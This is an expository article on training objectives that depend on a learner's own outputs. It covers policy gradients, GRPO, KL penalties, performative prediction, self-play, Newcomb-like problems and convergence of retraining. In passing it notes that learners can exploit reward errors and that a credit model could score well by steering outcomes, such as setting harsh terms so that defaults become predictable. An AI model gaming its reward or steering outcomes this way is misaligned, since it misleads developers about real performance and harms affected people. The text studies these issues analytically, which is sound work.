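# Training objectives that depend on the learner's own output distribution

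## What does it mean for an objective to depend on the learner's own outputs?

A machine-learning program improves by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to raise a score, called the training objective. In most textbook cases, the score for each output doesn't depend on the learner's other outputs. A spam filter, for example, is scored on whether it labels each email correctly, regardless of how it labels the others. With other objectives, an output's score depends on how often the learner produces it, what else the learner produces, or how people and other programs have responded to the learner's behaviour. For example, a bank's credit model can change which customers default, and developers may reward a chatbot for variety or train a game-playing program against copies of itself. Researchers have studied such cases under separate names, including performative prediction,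 convex reinforcement learning and learning in games, but in all of them the objective is no longer a plain average of fixed scores.

### Policies, rewards and gradients

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that actions with high rewards become more likely. The program's policy, written π, is its rule for choosing actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines a policy as a function from each state to a probability distribution over actions. When a language model answers a prompt, the state is the prompt and the action is the complete answer. The episode usually ends after one answer, because the answer does not determine the next prompt.

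Suppose someone asks a model what to cook tonight, and the model suggests pasta with probability 0.6, curry with 0.3 and soup with 0.1. Those three numbers are its output distribution for this prompt. Suppose also that the rewards are 0.8 for pasta, 1.0 for curry and 0.5 for soup. The expected reward is the average reward, weighted by how often each answer comes up:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.83

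Here y runs over the possible answers and r(y) is the reward for answer y.

The probabilities come out of a neural network with parameters θ. The gradient of J, written ∇J, is the direction in which a small change of θ raises J fastest, and gradient ascent takes repeated small steps that way: θ ← θ + α∇J, where α is the step size. Nobody can sum over everything a language model might write, so training has to work from samples. A standard identity, which Lambert derives, makes this possible:

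∇J = E[ r(y) ∇log π(y) ]

E is the average over answers that the current policy generates. In practice, one samples answers, computes for each the parameter change that would make it more probable, and weights that change by the answer's reward. The derivation makes the easily overlooked assumption that r(y) does not depend on θ.

Group-based training is a practical version of this recipe. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced the best-known form, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and used it for the model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question, the company sampled 16 answers, scored them, and converted each reward into an "advantage" by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and a right answer earns 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets about +1.73 and each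 wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with a cap that removes the incentive to change an answer's probability too much in one update. Because GRPO compares answers within a group, it doesn't need a second network to estimate the expected reward. If all 16 answers to a question earn the same reward, the comparison provides no training signal.

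### Why fixed rewards never require randomness

Expected reward is linear in the output distribution. Moving one percentage point of probability from soup to curry adds 0.005 to the dinner score, whatever the other probabilities are. Tossing a fair coin to choose between a policy that scores 0.8 and one that scores 0.6 has an expected score of 0.7.

A linear function over a set of probability distributions reaches its maximum at a corner of the set, which here is a policy that puts all its probability on one answer. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives this as the reason deterministic policies suffice for a single agent. The maximum is at a corner because an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. For the dinner prompt, the best policy is to suggest curry every time, for a score of 1.0. If pasta also scored 1.0, any mixture of the two would do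 equally well, but no better.

The same holds for tasks with many steps. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, use the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. Expected reward is then the sum of r(s, a) times the occupancy of state s and action a, which is again linear, and again some deterministic policy is optimal. (The linearity is in the probabilities and not in the network's parameters. Gradient ascent on θ can still be slow or get stuck.)

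Training on a fixed reward therefore does nothing to preserve variety. In *Poly-EPO*, Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026) describe how, in practice, pretrained language models start with diverse answers and reinforcement learning quickly narrows them to a few high-reward behaviours. Linearity alone does not force this narrowing when many answers tie for the best reward, but it does not prevent it either.

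### When the score depends on the policy

In a distribution-dependent objective the reward takes the policy as a second argument:

J(π) = E[ r(a, π) ], where the action a comes from π

More generally, J(π) = F(π) for some nonlinear function F of the whole output distribution.

Orney and colleagues give a precise test for one large family of objectives, those that reward sets of answers. The test requires that the expected score cannot be rewritten as an average of per-answer rewards g(y) with g independent of the policy. Independence matters because such a rewriting always exists if g can depend on the policy. Suppose a rule gives a reward of 1 if two sampled dinner suggestions differ and 0 if they match. The expected reward for a suggestion y is the probability that the other one differs, so g(y) = 1 − π(y). If the policy suggests pasta with probability 0.6, curry with 0.3 and soup with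 0.1, then g is 0.4 for pasta, 0.7 for curry and 0.9 for soup, and the overall score is 0.54. These values act as ordinary rewards only for the current policy. If training makes soup more common, its reward falls below 0.9.

The extra dependence also changes the gradient. By the product rule,

∇J = Σ r(a, π) ∇π(a) + Σ π(a) ∇r(a, π)

With fixed rewards, the second sum is zero, so the sampling identity above gives the full gradient. With policy-dependent rewards, the full gradient includes both sums. The frozen-reward gradient is the first sum alone, which a developer can compute by treating the current rewards as constants.

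GRPO on its own does not meet the definition, even though an answer's advantage depends on the other answers in its group. Lambert shows that subtracting a baseline that does not vary with the chosen action leaves the expected gradient unchanged, and GRPO's group mean amounts to such a baseline up to a constant factor (dividing by the standard deviation is different, since it changes how much each prompt counts). If correctness determines the rewards, the target is still ordinary expected reward. GRPO does meet the definition when the rewards themselves come from the group. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) lists several proposals of this kind for training without an answer key, including a reward for matching the majority of the model's own answers.

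The most familiar distribution-dependent term in language-model training is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current policy and a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the current policy's answers. It is zero when the two agree and grows as they part. Subtracting β times this quantity gives

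J(π) = E[ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

in which the policy's own probabilities appear inside the score. Developers add it because a learned reward is only a stand-in for what people want, and without some restraint, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, training can collapse onto a narrow set of answers that exploit the reward's errors. The best policy under the penalty has a known form: multiply each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β) and rescale so that the results sum to one. If the dinner model's starting probabilities are the reference and β is 0.2, the optimum is about 57% curry, 42% pasta and 2% soup. At β = 0.05 curry rises to 96%. Lambert reports that most systems trained on human preferences still used the penalty in 2026, whereas many that train on checkable answers have dropped it. DeepSeek-R1 sits in between, with a coefficient of 0.001 and a reference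 model that its developers replaced every 400 steps.

### Three routes of dependence

**Through the world.** Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, describe a bank that estimates a loan applicant's risk of default and charges a higher interest rate where the estimate is high. The higher rate makes default more likely. Put illustrative numbers on it: an applicant would default with probability 10% at the normal rate and 20% at the high one. A model that predicts 10% is then right, and so is a model that predicts 20%, because each leads to the rate that bears it out. Perdomo and colleagues write the objective, which they call performative risk, as

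PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], where the data point z comes from D(θ)

The loss ℓ is the penalty for a bad prediction, and the distribution map D maps a deployed model to the data that deploying it produces. Ordinary supervised learning is the special case in which D(θ) is the same for every θ.

**Through the scoring rule.** Here the world may be perfectly still, and the dependence comes from how the designer awards points. A radio station's programmer who values variety judges a song partly by how often the station has already played it. The corresponding formula adds a bonus to the task reward:

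J(π) = E[ r(y) + λ d(y, π) ]

where d is larger for rarer answers and λ sets its weight. With d(y, π) = −log π(y), the average bonus is the entropy of the output distribution, a standard measure of spread. Orney and colleagues object to additive bonuses on the ground that an answer can collect points by being good or by being unusual, with no pressure to combine the two, so that results hinge on a careful choice of λ. Their alternative, which builds on *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), scores a set of answers by its average reward multiplied by its diversity. A set that is all wrong or all alike then scores low however well it does on the other count.

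**Through other learners.** A motorway might take 10 minutes when empty and 30 when everyone uses it, while a side road always takes 25. No driver can say which is faster without knowing what the other drivers, many of them following the same navigation app, are about to do. Self-play, in which a program trains against copies of itself, has the same structure. If u(a, b) is the payoff for playing a when the opponent plays b, a policy that meets its own copy scores

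J(π) = E[ u(a, b) ], where a and b both come from π

Each probability now multiplies another, so the objective is quadratic. According to Garrido-Merchán, a learner faces a standard problem with a linear objective when its opponents' policies are fixed, but not when the opponents are also learning.

These routes overlap. Perdomo and colleagues include traffic forecasts among their examples, and a forecaster can reasonably treat drivers as part of the environment. One could also model each driver as a learner, which would raise different questions about the same traffic jam.

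### Why the best policy may have to randomise

Return to dinner with only two options, curry at reward 1.0 and pasta at 0.8, and let p be the probability of curry. Add a bonus of 0.25 whenever two sampled suggestions differ, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). The objective is

J(p) = p + 0.8(1 − p) + 0.25 × 2p(1 − p)

Always suggesting curry scores 1.0 and always suggesting pasta scores 0.8. The maximum score is 1.045, at p = 0.7, so this mixture scores higher than either deterministic policy. No fixed reward could make p = 0.7 the only optimum, because it is optimal only if curry and pasta have equal rewards, and then every other value of p is optimal too. Zahavy and colleagues prove more generally that for some goals, there is no fixed reward whose best policies are exactly the policies that achieve the goal.

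A nonlinear objective does not always favour mixing. If the variety bonus is 0.1 or less, pure curry is optimal again. If the designer instead gives the 0.25 bonus when two suggestions match, the objective becomes convex in p, with a peak of 1.25 at pure curry and another of 1.05 at pure pasta. Gradient ascent reaches the curry peak if it starts above p = 0.3 and the pasta peak if it starts below. A model that begins by suggesting curry a quarter of the time therefore ends up always suggesting pasta, although users like pasta less and the objective is lower there.

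### The questions that follow

"The best policy" has one meaning when rewards are fixed, but more than one when they change with the policy. The prisoner's dilemma, a standard two-player game, shows the difference. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. Suppose a program plays a copy of itself and cooperates with probability p. Counting the effect of p on both players, the average payoff is 1 + 3p − p², which is highest at p = 1, so the full gradient leads to cooperation and a payoff of 3. If the copy's behaviour is held fixed, defecting always yields 1 + p more than cooperating, so the frozen-reward gradient leads to p = 0 and a payoff of 1. The developer's choice of gradient therefore determines whether training seeks the highest score or only a policy that is best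 given the conditions it has itself created.

Repeated retraining may also never converge. When a bank refits its model to last year's borrowers and then uses the new model, it will change next year's borrowers. Perdomo and colleagues study when such retraining has a stable point, when it converges to that point, and when the predictions there are good.

The gradient is also harder to estimate, because its second sum depends on how rewards would shift if the policy changed, and a batch of samples shows only the rewards the current policy earned. The designer of the variety bonus can work out that shift, but a bank generally does not know its own distribution map and has to learn about it by deploying models.

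A learner that influences its own score can raise it in more than one way. A credit model graded on accuracy could learn to predict more accurately which applicants will default, or it could set terms so harsh that almost everyone in the high-risk group defaults, which would make that group very easy to predict.

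## Does training seek the best policy or a self-consistent one?

In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, the full gradient leads a program to cooperate and the frozen-reward gradient leads it to defect. Written as averages over the policy's own actions, the full gradient is

∇J = E[ r(a, π) ∇log π(a) ] + E[ ∇r(a, π) ]

The first average, the frozen-reward gradient, is the gain from producing more of the outputs that currently score well. The second is the change in reward for outputs the program was already producing.

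Standard policy-gradient algorithms compute only the first. The proof of their central theorem in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) assumes that neither state transitions nor rewards depend on θ. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), that independence also lets a program improve without a model of its surroundings. If the rewards do react to the policy, the program gives no error message and continues to sample actions and reinforce the ones that scored well.

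A second term is sometimes harmless. *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011) derives a two-term gradient for a controller that is penalized for the energy some of its actions use. The average reward in a state changes with the policy only because the policy changes how often the controller takes each action. The reward for any given action stays fixed, so ordinary samples supply both terms.

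### Newcomb's problem as a training run

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, turned the puzzle into a learning problem. Their Newcomblike decision process is a standard reinforcement-learning environment with one change: rewards and transitions may depend on the policy's action probabilities as well as on the action taken. In their version of Newcomb's problem the opaque box is worth 10 and the transparent one 5, and the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p, where p is the program's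 own probability of taking only that box ("one-boxing"). So one-boxing earns 10p on average and two-boxing earns 5 + 10p. The policy as a whole earns

J(p) = p × 10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

The best policy is to one-box every time, for a score of 10.

With the rewards held fixed, raising p replaces an action worth 5 + 10p with one worth 10p, so the frozen-reward gradient is −5 at every p. The omitted term is +10, because both actions gain 10 for each unit by which p rises, so the full gradient is +5. A program that starts at p = 0.5 earns 7.5 on average. Frozen updates lower this to 5, while full updates would raise it to 10. Every batch of samples supports the frozen updates, because two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing in each batch. But the average reward falls throughout training under frozen updates, which a developer could notice on a reward curve.

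The result depends on whether the predictor predicts the action or the policy. If it predicts the action, perhaps because it has the program's random seed, one-boxing always earns 10 and two-boxing always earns 5. The rewards are then fixed, so ordinary training produces a one-boxer. Bell and colleagues think predicting the policy is more realistic for software, which can randomise its individual actions while its source code reveals the probabilities.

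The paper's everyday example is self-driving cars. Suppose a company has each car choose at random every morning between a careful and an aggressive driving style. Other drivers can't tell which style a car is using that day, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving may well perform better. Once thousands of cars are known to be careful, people start cutting them off, trips take longer and some of the safety benefit disappears. The randomised trial correctly compared the two styles while other drivers' behaviour stayed the same, but the company needed to know how well a policy would work after other drivers adapted to it.

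### When half the gradient is enough

Newcomb's rewards have the form they would have if the program were playing a game against a copy of itself. Let K(a, b) be the payoff for action a when the copy takes b, so that

r(a, π) = Σ K(a, b) π(b), summed over b

For Newcomb's problem, the payoffs are 10 if both one-box, 5 if both two-box, 15 for a lone two-boxer and 0 for a lone one-boxer, which makes it a prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the philosophers Allan Gibbard, William Harper and David Lewis noticed in the 1970s that when two players in a prisoner's dilemma think alike, each faces a Newcomb problem.

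The policy appears twice in J(π) = Σ π(a) K(a, b) π(b), so the full gradient has two parts for each action a:

Σ K(a, b) π(b) + Σ K(b, a) π(b), both summed over b

The first part is the reward *a* gets against the current policy, and the second is the reward the current policy gets against *a*. Frozen updates use only the first part.

If K is symmetric, meaning K(a, b) = K(b, a), the parts are equal and the frozen gradient is half the full one, so training moves in the right direction at half speed. If K is antisymmetric, meaning K(a, b) = −K(b, a), the parts cancel. The objective is then zero for every policy, but the frozen gradient usually isn't zero, so training keeps changing the policy even though no change can improve it. Any other K is the sum of a symmetric matrix, (K + Kᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric one, (K − Kᵀ)/2, where Kᵀ is K with rows and columns exchanged. The frozen gradient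 is half the full gradient plus the antisymmetric matrix's contribution. In Newcomb's problem, half the full gradient is +2.5 and the antisymmetric contribution is −7.5, which gives the −5 found above.

Adding a symmetric bonus to an ordinary reward can make frozen updates miss the best policy. In the dinner recommender example, curry earns a reward of 1.0 and pasta earns 0.8, with a bonus of 0.25 when two sampled suggestions differ. The bonus is symmetric, but the ordinary reward, written as the matrix K(a, b) = r(a), is not, because it ignores b. Frozen updates therefore count the reward in full but only half the bonus. They settle at 90% curry, which scores 1.025, while the best mixture is 70% curry, which scores 1.045. Doubling the bonus in the update would fix this.

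Biologists studied the same mathematics decades earlier. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, survey the replicator equation, in which π(a) is the share of a population that plays strategy a:

dπ(a)/dt = π(a) [ r(a, π) − J(π) ]

Under the replicator equation, strategies that earn more than the current average become more common and the rest become less common. A learning program follows this equation if it stores one logit per action, converts the logits into probabilities with softmax, and raises each logit at a rate equal to that action's current reward. *A geometric decomposition of finite games* (2024) describes the equation as steepest ascent on each player's own payoff, under a measure of distance that keeps probabilities from reaching zero. Plain gradient ascent on the logits also multiplies each action's rate by its probability, so it takes different paths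 but can come to rest at the same mixtures.

In the biological setting, when K is symmetric, the average payoff never falls and the population climbs it by the steepest route, as *Adaptive Fitness Landscape for Replicator Systems* (2017) explains. According to *Information Geometry and Evolutionary Game Theory* (2009), the population follows the gradient of half the average payoff, which grows at a rate equal to the variance of the rewards across the population. So progress is fast while some actions do much better than others, and stops once every action still in use earns the same reward.

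Economists call a game a potential game if the players' incentives follow the slope of some single function. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2011), in *Decompositions of two player games*, define a symmetric two-player potential game as one whose payoff matrix is a symmetric matrix plus a constant for each column. Each constant is a payoff that depends only on what the other player does. Hofbauer and Sigmund point out that these constants don't affect the replicator equation, since every strategy receives them equally.

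Newcomb's matrix gives the learner 10 when the predictor expects one-boxing, whichever action the learner takes, plus 5 for two-boxing. Frozen updates respond only to the 5, so they steadily increase 5(1 − p), where p is the probability of one-boxing, while the developer wanted to increase 5 + 5p. Newcomb's problem is thus a potential game, and training on it converges smoothly. Hwang and Rey-Bellet's criterion implies that every such game with two actions is a potential game. Smooth convergence is therefore no evidence that training is improving the actual objective.

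### Circling

With three actions, updates can cycle forever. In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, so K is antisymmetric. *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games* (2023) uses the fact that any policy then averages zero against itself. If a program plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter each, paper scores 0.25 on average and scissors −0.25, so frozen updates shift probability towards paper. As paper becomes common, scissors starts to win, and as scissors becomes common, rock does.

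Boone and Piliouras (2019), in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann*, worked out what the replicator equation does for every antisymmetric K. The result depends on whether some policy that uses all the actions is a Nash equilibrium, meaning here that no action does better against the policy than the policy itself does. If such a policy exists, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, and with three actions each path is a closed loop. If none exists, some actions die out. One of their examples adds a fourth move, "fork", to rock, paper and scissors, and fork loses 10 to each of the others. A population that starts with equal shares of all four moves ends up at an even split of rock, paper and scissors. If it starts with slightly more of one move and less of another, fork still dies out, but the population then cycles among the other three.

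These results assume infinitely small steps. Boone and Piliouras cite earlier work in which finite steps turned the loops into outward spirals, with the policy getting closer and closer to playing only one move at any given time. Preferences among language-model answers can also be cyclic, so this behavior is relevant beyond children's games.

Changing the stakes in rock-paper-scissors shows how a game's symmetric and antisymmetric parts combine. Suppose a win is worth w and a loss is worth −l. Hwang and Rey-Bellet split this game into an antisymmetric part, which is standard rock-paper-scissors multiplied by (w + l)/2, and a symmetric part, which gives each player (w − l)/2 whenever their moves differ. The symmetric part rewards variety when w is greater than l and penalizes it when w is smaller. Hofbauer and Sigmund show that under the replicator equation, paths spiral in to the even split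 among the three moves in the first case and out to the edges in the second.

Not every reward is pairwise. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) defines problems with any number of "dependants", parts of the environment whose behaviour is a function of the agent's policy. If n dependants all copy the policy and the payoff doesn't depend on who takes which action, then by the same algebra the frozen gradient is 1/(n + 1) of the full one. With curved dependence, the payoff matrix itself changes, as it does with the traffic on a congested road. According to *On Zero-sum Game Representation for Replicator Dynamics* (2025), such cases quickly become intractable to analyse.

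### What a value-based learner can converge to

Bell and colleagues studied value-based learners, which don't follow a policy gradient. A value-based learner estimates how much reward each action brings, called the action's Q-value, and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. An ε-greedy learner takes the top action except for a small fraction ε of the time, when it explores. A softmax learner picks actions with probabilities that rise with their Q-values, and a "temperature" sets how random its choices are. Both become less random as training goes on.

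If such a learner settles on a policy, its Q-values come to match the rewards that policy produces. If the policy still used an action that was worse than another, the Q-values would eventually reflect this and the policy would shift towards the better action. The learner can therefore settle only on a policy that uses only the best actions given that policy. Bell and colleagues call these policies strongly ratifiable. They prove that any value-based learner whose policy converges must end at one, provided that its estimates become accurate and it comes to favour the actions with the highest estimates. Strongly ratifiable policies are the counterpart of stable points in performative prediction, where retraining a model on the data it produces returns the same model.

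In Newcomb's problem, only constant two-boxing qualifies, but the result differs in other problems. In Death in Damascus, a puzzle that Gibbard and Harper took from an old story, you can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death will come tomorrow to the city where he expects to find you. Surviving is worth 10, and Death picks each city with the same probability as you do. In the coordination game, a program and its copy each choose a or b. They each get 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. The table also includes a loss-averse version of rock-paper-scissors from the same paper, in which a win scores 1 and a loss scores −10.

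| Problem | Best policy (score) | Strongly ratifiable policies (score) |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | always one-box (10) | always two-box (5) |
| Death in Damascus | even split (5) | even split (5) |
| Coordination game | always a (2) | always a (2); always b (1); a one time in three (0.67) |
| Loss-averse rock-paper-scissors | always the same move (0) | even three-way split (−3) |

Death in Damascus and the coordination game have symmetric payoffs, and in both the best policy is ratifiable. The coordination game also has two worse ratifiable policies, "always b" and a mixture of a and b that scores lower than any other mixture of the two. Frozen and full updates both move away from that mixture, but both can get stuck at "always b". In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, the only ratifiable policy is the worst possible one. A program that always plays rock draws every game against its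 copy, but playing paper against that copy would earn 1, so a learner that explores doesn't keep playing only rock.

At least one strongly ratifiable policy exists whenever rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy. Bell and colleagues prove this with Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, the same kind of tool used to prove that Nash equilibria exist. Without continuity, there may be no such policy. If Death always went to whichever city you were more likely to choose, and to Damascus in a tie, then one city would be certain death and the other safe, whatever your probabilities were. A strongly ratifiable policy would have to choose the safe city every time, but Death would then go to that city, so it would not be safe.

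Exploration also matters, because a learner that stops trying some actions has no accurate estimates for them. Its final policy need only be weakly ratifiable, meaning that all the actions it still uses are equally good. Every deterministic policy is weakly ratifiable, including one-boxing, so in Newcomb's problem a learner that stops exploring early can do better than one that never stops. But the best policy may not be even weakly ratifiable. In another example from the paper, both actions lose 100 times the squared distance of the policy from an even split, and the first action always earns 1 more than the second. The best policy takes the first action 50.5% of the time and scores about 0.5. A learner cannot stay at that policy, because the first action is still better by 1. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to always take the first action, which scores −24.

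A learner may fail to reach a ratifiable policy even when one exists. In Death in Damascus, an ε-greedy learner cannot converge because it never splits its choices evenly, but a softmax learner might. Bell and colleagues ran tens of thousands of simulations on a variant in which meeting Death in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5, so the ratifiable policy is to choose Aleppo with probability 2/3. The softmax learner reliably found this policy if its temperature fell slowly enough.

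Softmax doesn't always make a learner's policy converge. Bell and colleagues built a counterexample with three actions, the Repellor Problem. The actions form a ring, and each action's reward includes the probability of choosing the next one. When all three probabilities are above a quarter, an extra reward favours the most probable action. The only ratifiable policy gives all three actions equal probability, and a learner near that policy moves away from it. Bell and colleagues prove that the learner's policy almost surely never converges, under conditions that a softmax learner with falling temperature meets.

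The evidence on loss-averse rock-paper-scissors is weaker. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither kind of learner converges there. In five runs with an ε-greedy learner, the program switched between moves in longer and longer cycles. Hofbauer and Sigmund's result for the replicator equation also suggests non-convergence, since paths must spiral outwards when losses outweigh wins. They add that even the long-run averages of such paths need not settle.

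Bell and colleagues left policy-gradient methods as an open question. For pairwise rewards, older theory partly answers it. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that under the replicator equation, a path that begins with every action in use can converge only to a Nash equilibrium. Bell and colleagues observe that when an agent plays against a copy of itself, ratifiable policies and symmetric Nash equilibria are the same. So frozen policy-gradient updates of the replicator type face the same restriction as Q-learning, because both methods score each action under the current policy.

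An alternative is to score whole policies. Bell and colleagues mention networks that predict expected reward as a function of the policy, but question how practical these are. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites their theorems as a reason to evaluate policies more directly, and implements an agent for small Newcomb-like problems with a single state. Both approaches face the problem that a program that has only run one policy has no data on the rewards another would earn.

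### Is ratifiability a mark of rationality?

Bell and colleagues took the term "ratifiability" from philosophy. Richard Jeffrey introduced it in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*, and Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, calls it an equilibrium concept for individual choice. The idea separates a decision from the act it selects. You suppose that you have made a final decision to perform an act, update your beliefs about the world given that decision, and check whether the act still looks best. In Newcomb's problem, someone who has decided to one-box should expect the opaque box to be full, and then taking both boxes looks better by $1,000. Someone who has decided to two-box still finds two-boxing best, so only two-boxing is ratifiable.

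Jeffrey's evidential decision theory rates acts by the outcomes they are evidence for, which on its own favours one-boxing. He added ratifiability to make its recommendations match those of causal decision theory, which rates acts by the outcomes they cause and recommends two-boxing, but he later conceded that the two theories still disagree in some cases.

Philosophers don't agree that a rational choice has to be ratifiable. One difficulty is that a problem may have no ratifiable option, or several. In Death in Damascus neither city is ratifiable, though tossing a coin is if Death can't predict the toss. Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce accept that deliberation may end in a set of probabilities instead of a choice, but disagree on whether the person's future regret counts against the resulting act. Arif Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood reply that deliberation is supposed to end in a choice. For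 cases with several candidates, Dmitri Gallow and David Barnett propose degrees of ratifiability, measured by how far an option beats its rival supposing you take it. In the coordination game this measure gives 2 for a and 1 for b, which is the sensible ranking. In Newcomb's problem it gives +5 for two-boxing and −5 for one-boxing, so it won't persuade anyone who favours one-boxing. Jack Spencer objects that in some cases the proposal rules out the option with the best prospects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the matter as an open problem.

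A developer may not need to settle whether one-boxing is rational before deciding how to train. Many causal decision theorists grant that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor makes its prediction, even though they think one-boxing is irrational once the boxes are in place. Training a policy is much more like cultivating that disposition than like choosing between boxes already in place. A developer who accepts every argument for two-boxing can therefore still want the full gradient, because the developer chooses the policy and the predictor responds to it.

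## When does retraining on data the model has influenced settle down?

A bank that doesn't know its distribution map can't compute the full gradient, but it can still refit its model to each year's new data and deploy the result. Perdomo and colleagues call this procedure repeated risk minimisation. Each refit treats the latest data as fixed, so it follows the frozen-reward gradient to the best model for those data before the data change again.

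Their definitions all come from one function of two models. Let

DPR(θ, φ) = E[ ℓ(z; φ) ], where z comes from D(θ)

DPR(θ, φ) is the average loss of model φ on the data that deploying θ produces. Retraining replaces θ with the φ that minimizes DPR(θ, φ). At a stable point, that φ is θ itself. The performative optimum is instead the θ that minimizes the performative risk, DPR(θ, θ).

### A coin whose bias follows the forecast

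In Perdomo and colleagues' smallest example, a feature X is either +1 or −1, and the model predicts that a coin will land heads with probability ½ + θX. The coin actually lands heads with probability ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is how much X tilts the coin on its own and ε is how strongly the forecast influences it. The loss is the squared error. Here, both μ and ε are 0.2.

Fitting the model to data from before any deployment, when θ was 0, gives the ordinary supervised answer of 0.20. Deploying that model increases the tilt to 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.24, so the next refit gives 0.24. The following refit gives 0.248, and the sequence approaches μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. At this stable point, the model predicts a 75% chance of heads when X is +1, which matches how often heads comes up.

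The performative risk is 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.33. So the optimal model predicts 83% heads, although the true frequency under that model is 77%. Its loss is 0.1833, compared with 0.1875 at the stable point.

Exaggeration pays because the squared error has two parts, the coin's randomness and the forecast's bias. A more lopsided coin is less random. Moving θ from 0.25 to 0.33 reduces the first part from 0.1875 to 0.1789 and adds only 0.0044 of bias. Retraining never finds this improvement, because on any fixed set of data an exaggerated forecast is simply a worse forecast. (Scoring well by changing what one predicts is steering, which a later section takes up.)

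### The contraction theorem

In the coin example, each refit reduces the distance to the stable point to a fifth of what it was: 0.05, then 0.01, then 0.002. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges like this whenever

ρ = εβ/γ < 1

The sensitivity ε limits how much the data change when the model changes. If two models' parameters are a distance d apart, the data distributions they produce differ by at most εd in earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. In the paper's loan simulation, applicants change features such as their number of open credit lines by ε times the weight the model gives those features, so ε reflects how easily people can adapt to the model.

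The smoothness β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point or the parameters change. The strong convexity γ is the loss's minimum curvature, so the slope grows by at least γ per unit of distance from the best parameters. For the coin, β and γ are both 2, so ρ equals ε, which is 0.2.

The proof compares two deployed models, θ and θ′. Let G(θ) and G(θ′) be the models that retraining returns, and assume that neither minimum is at the edge of the allowed range.

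1. At G(θ′), the average loss on the data from θ′ has slope zero.
2. The data from θ are at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ away, so the average loss on them has a slope of at most βε‖θ − θ′‖ at the same point.
3. That slope is also at least γ times the distance from G(θ′) to G(θ), where the loss on the data from θ is lowest.
4. Therefore ‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − θ′‖.

If ρ is below 1, retraining brings any two models closer together. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees exactly one stable point, and retraining converges to it from any start. Convergence can be slow when ρ is close to 1. Reducing the error a thousandfold takes at most 10 rounds at ρ = 0.5 but can take 688 at ρ = 0.99.

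Retraining may never settle if the loss has no curvature, even when the model's influence on the data is weak. Suppose the loss is yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome y is a tiny positive multiple of the deployed θ. A slightly positive θ makes y positive, so the best refit is −1. That makes y negative, so the next refit is +1, and the model alternates between −1 and +1 forever. A quadratic penalty on θ would add curvature, but in general it also moves the stable point.

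When the loss is strongly convex, the stable point is at most 2Lε/γ from the optimum, where L is an upper limit on how fast the loss changes with the data. For the coin with θ capped at 0.5, the bound is 0.2 and the actual distance is 0.083.

### When the data react abruptly

Decisions often depend on a cutoff, so the data can change abruptly when the model changes slightly. Suppose a school predicts a student's risk θ of dropping out. If θ is above ½, the school provides a tutor and the student graduates (outcome 0). If θ is ½ or lower, the school provides no tutor and the student drops out (outcome 1).

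When the model is refit to a single outcome with squared error, the best prediction is that outcome. If the model predicts 0, the student drops out, so the refit predicts 1. The student then gets a tutor and graduates, so the next refit predicts 0. Retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever, with the largest possible loss in every round. No stable point exists. The performative optimum is ½, with a loss of 0.25.

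If the data change continuously, the loss is convex and continuous, and the parameters stay in a bounded region, a stable point exists however large ρ is. However, *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding one is PPAD-hard once ρ passes 1. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows an efficient general method. The standard example is finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game.

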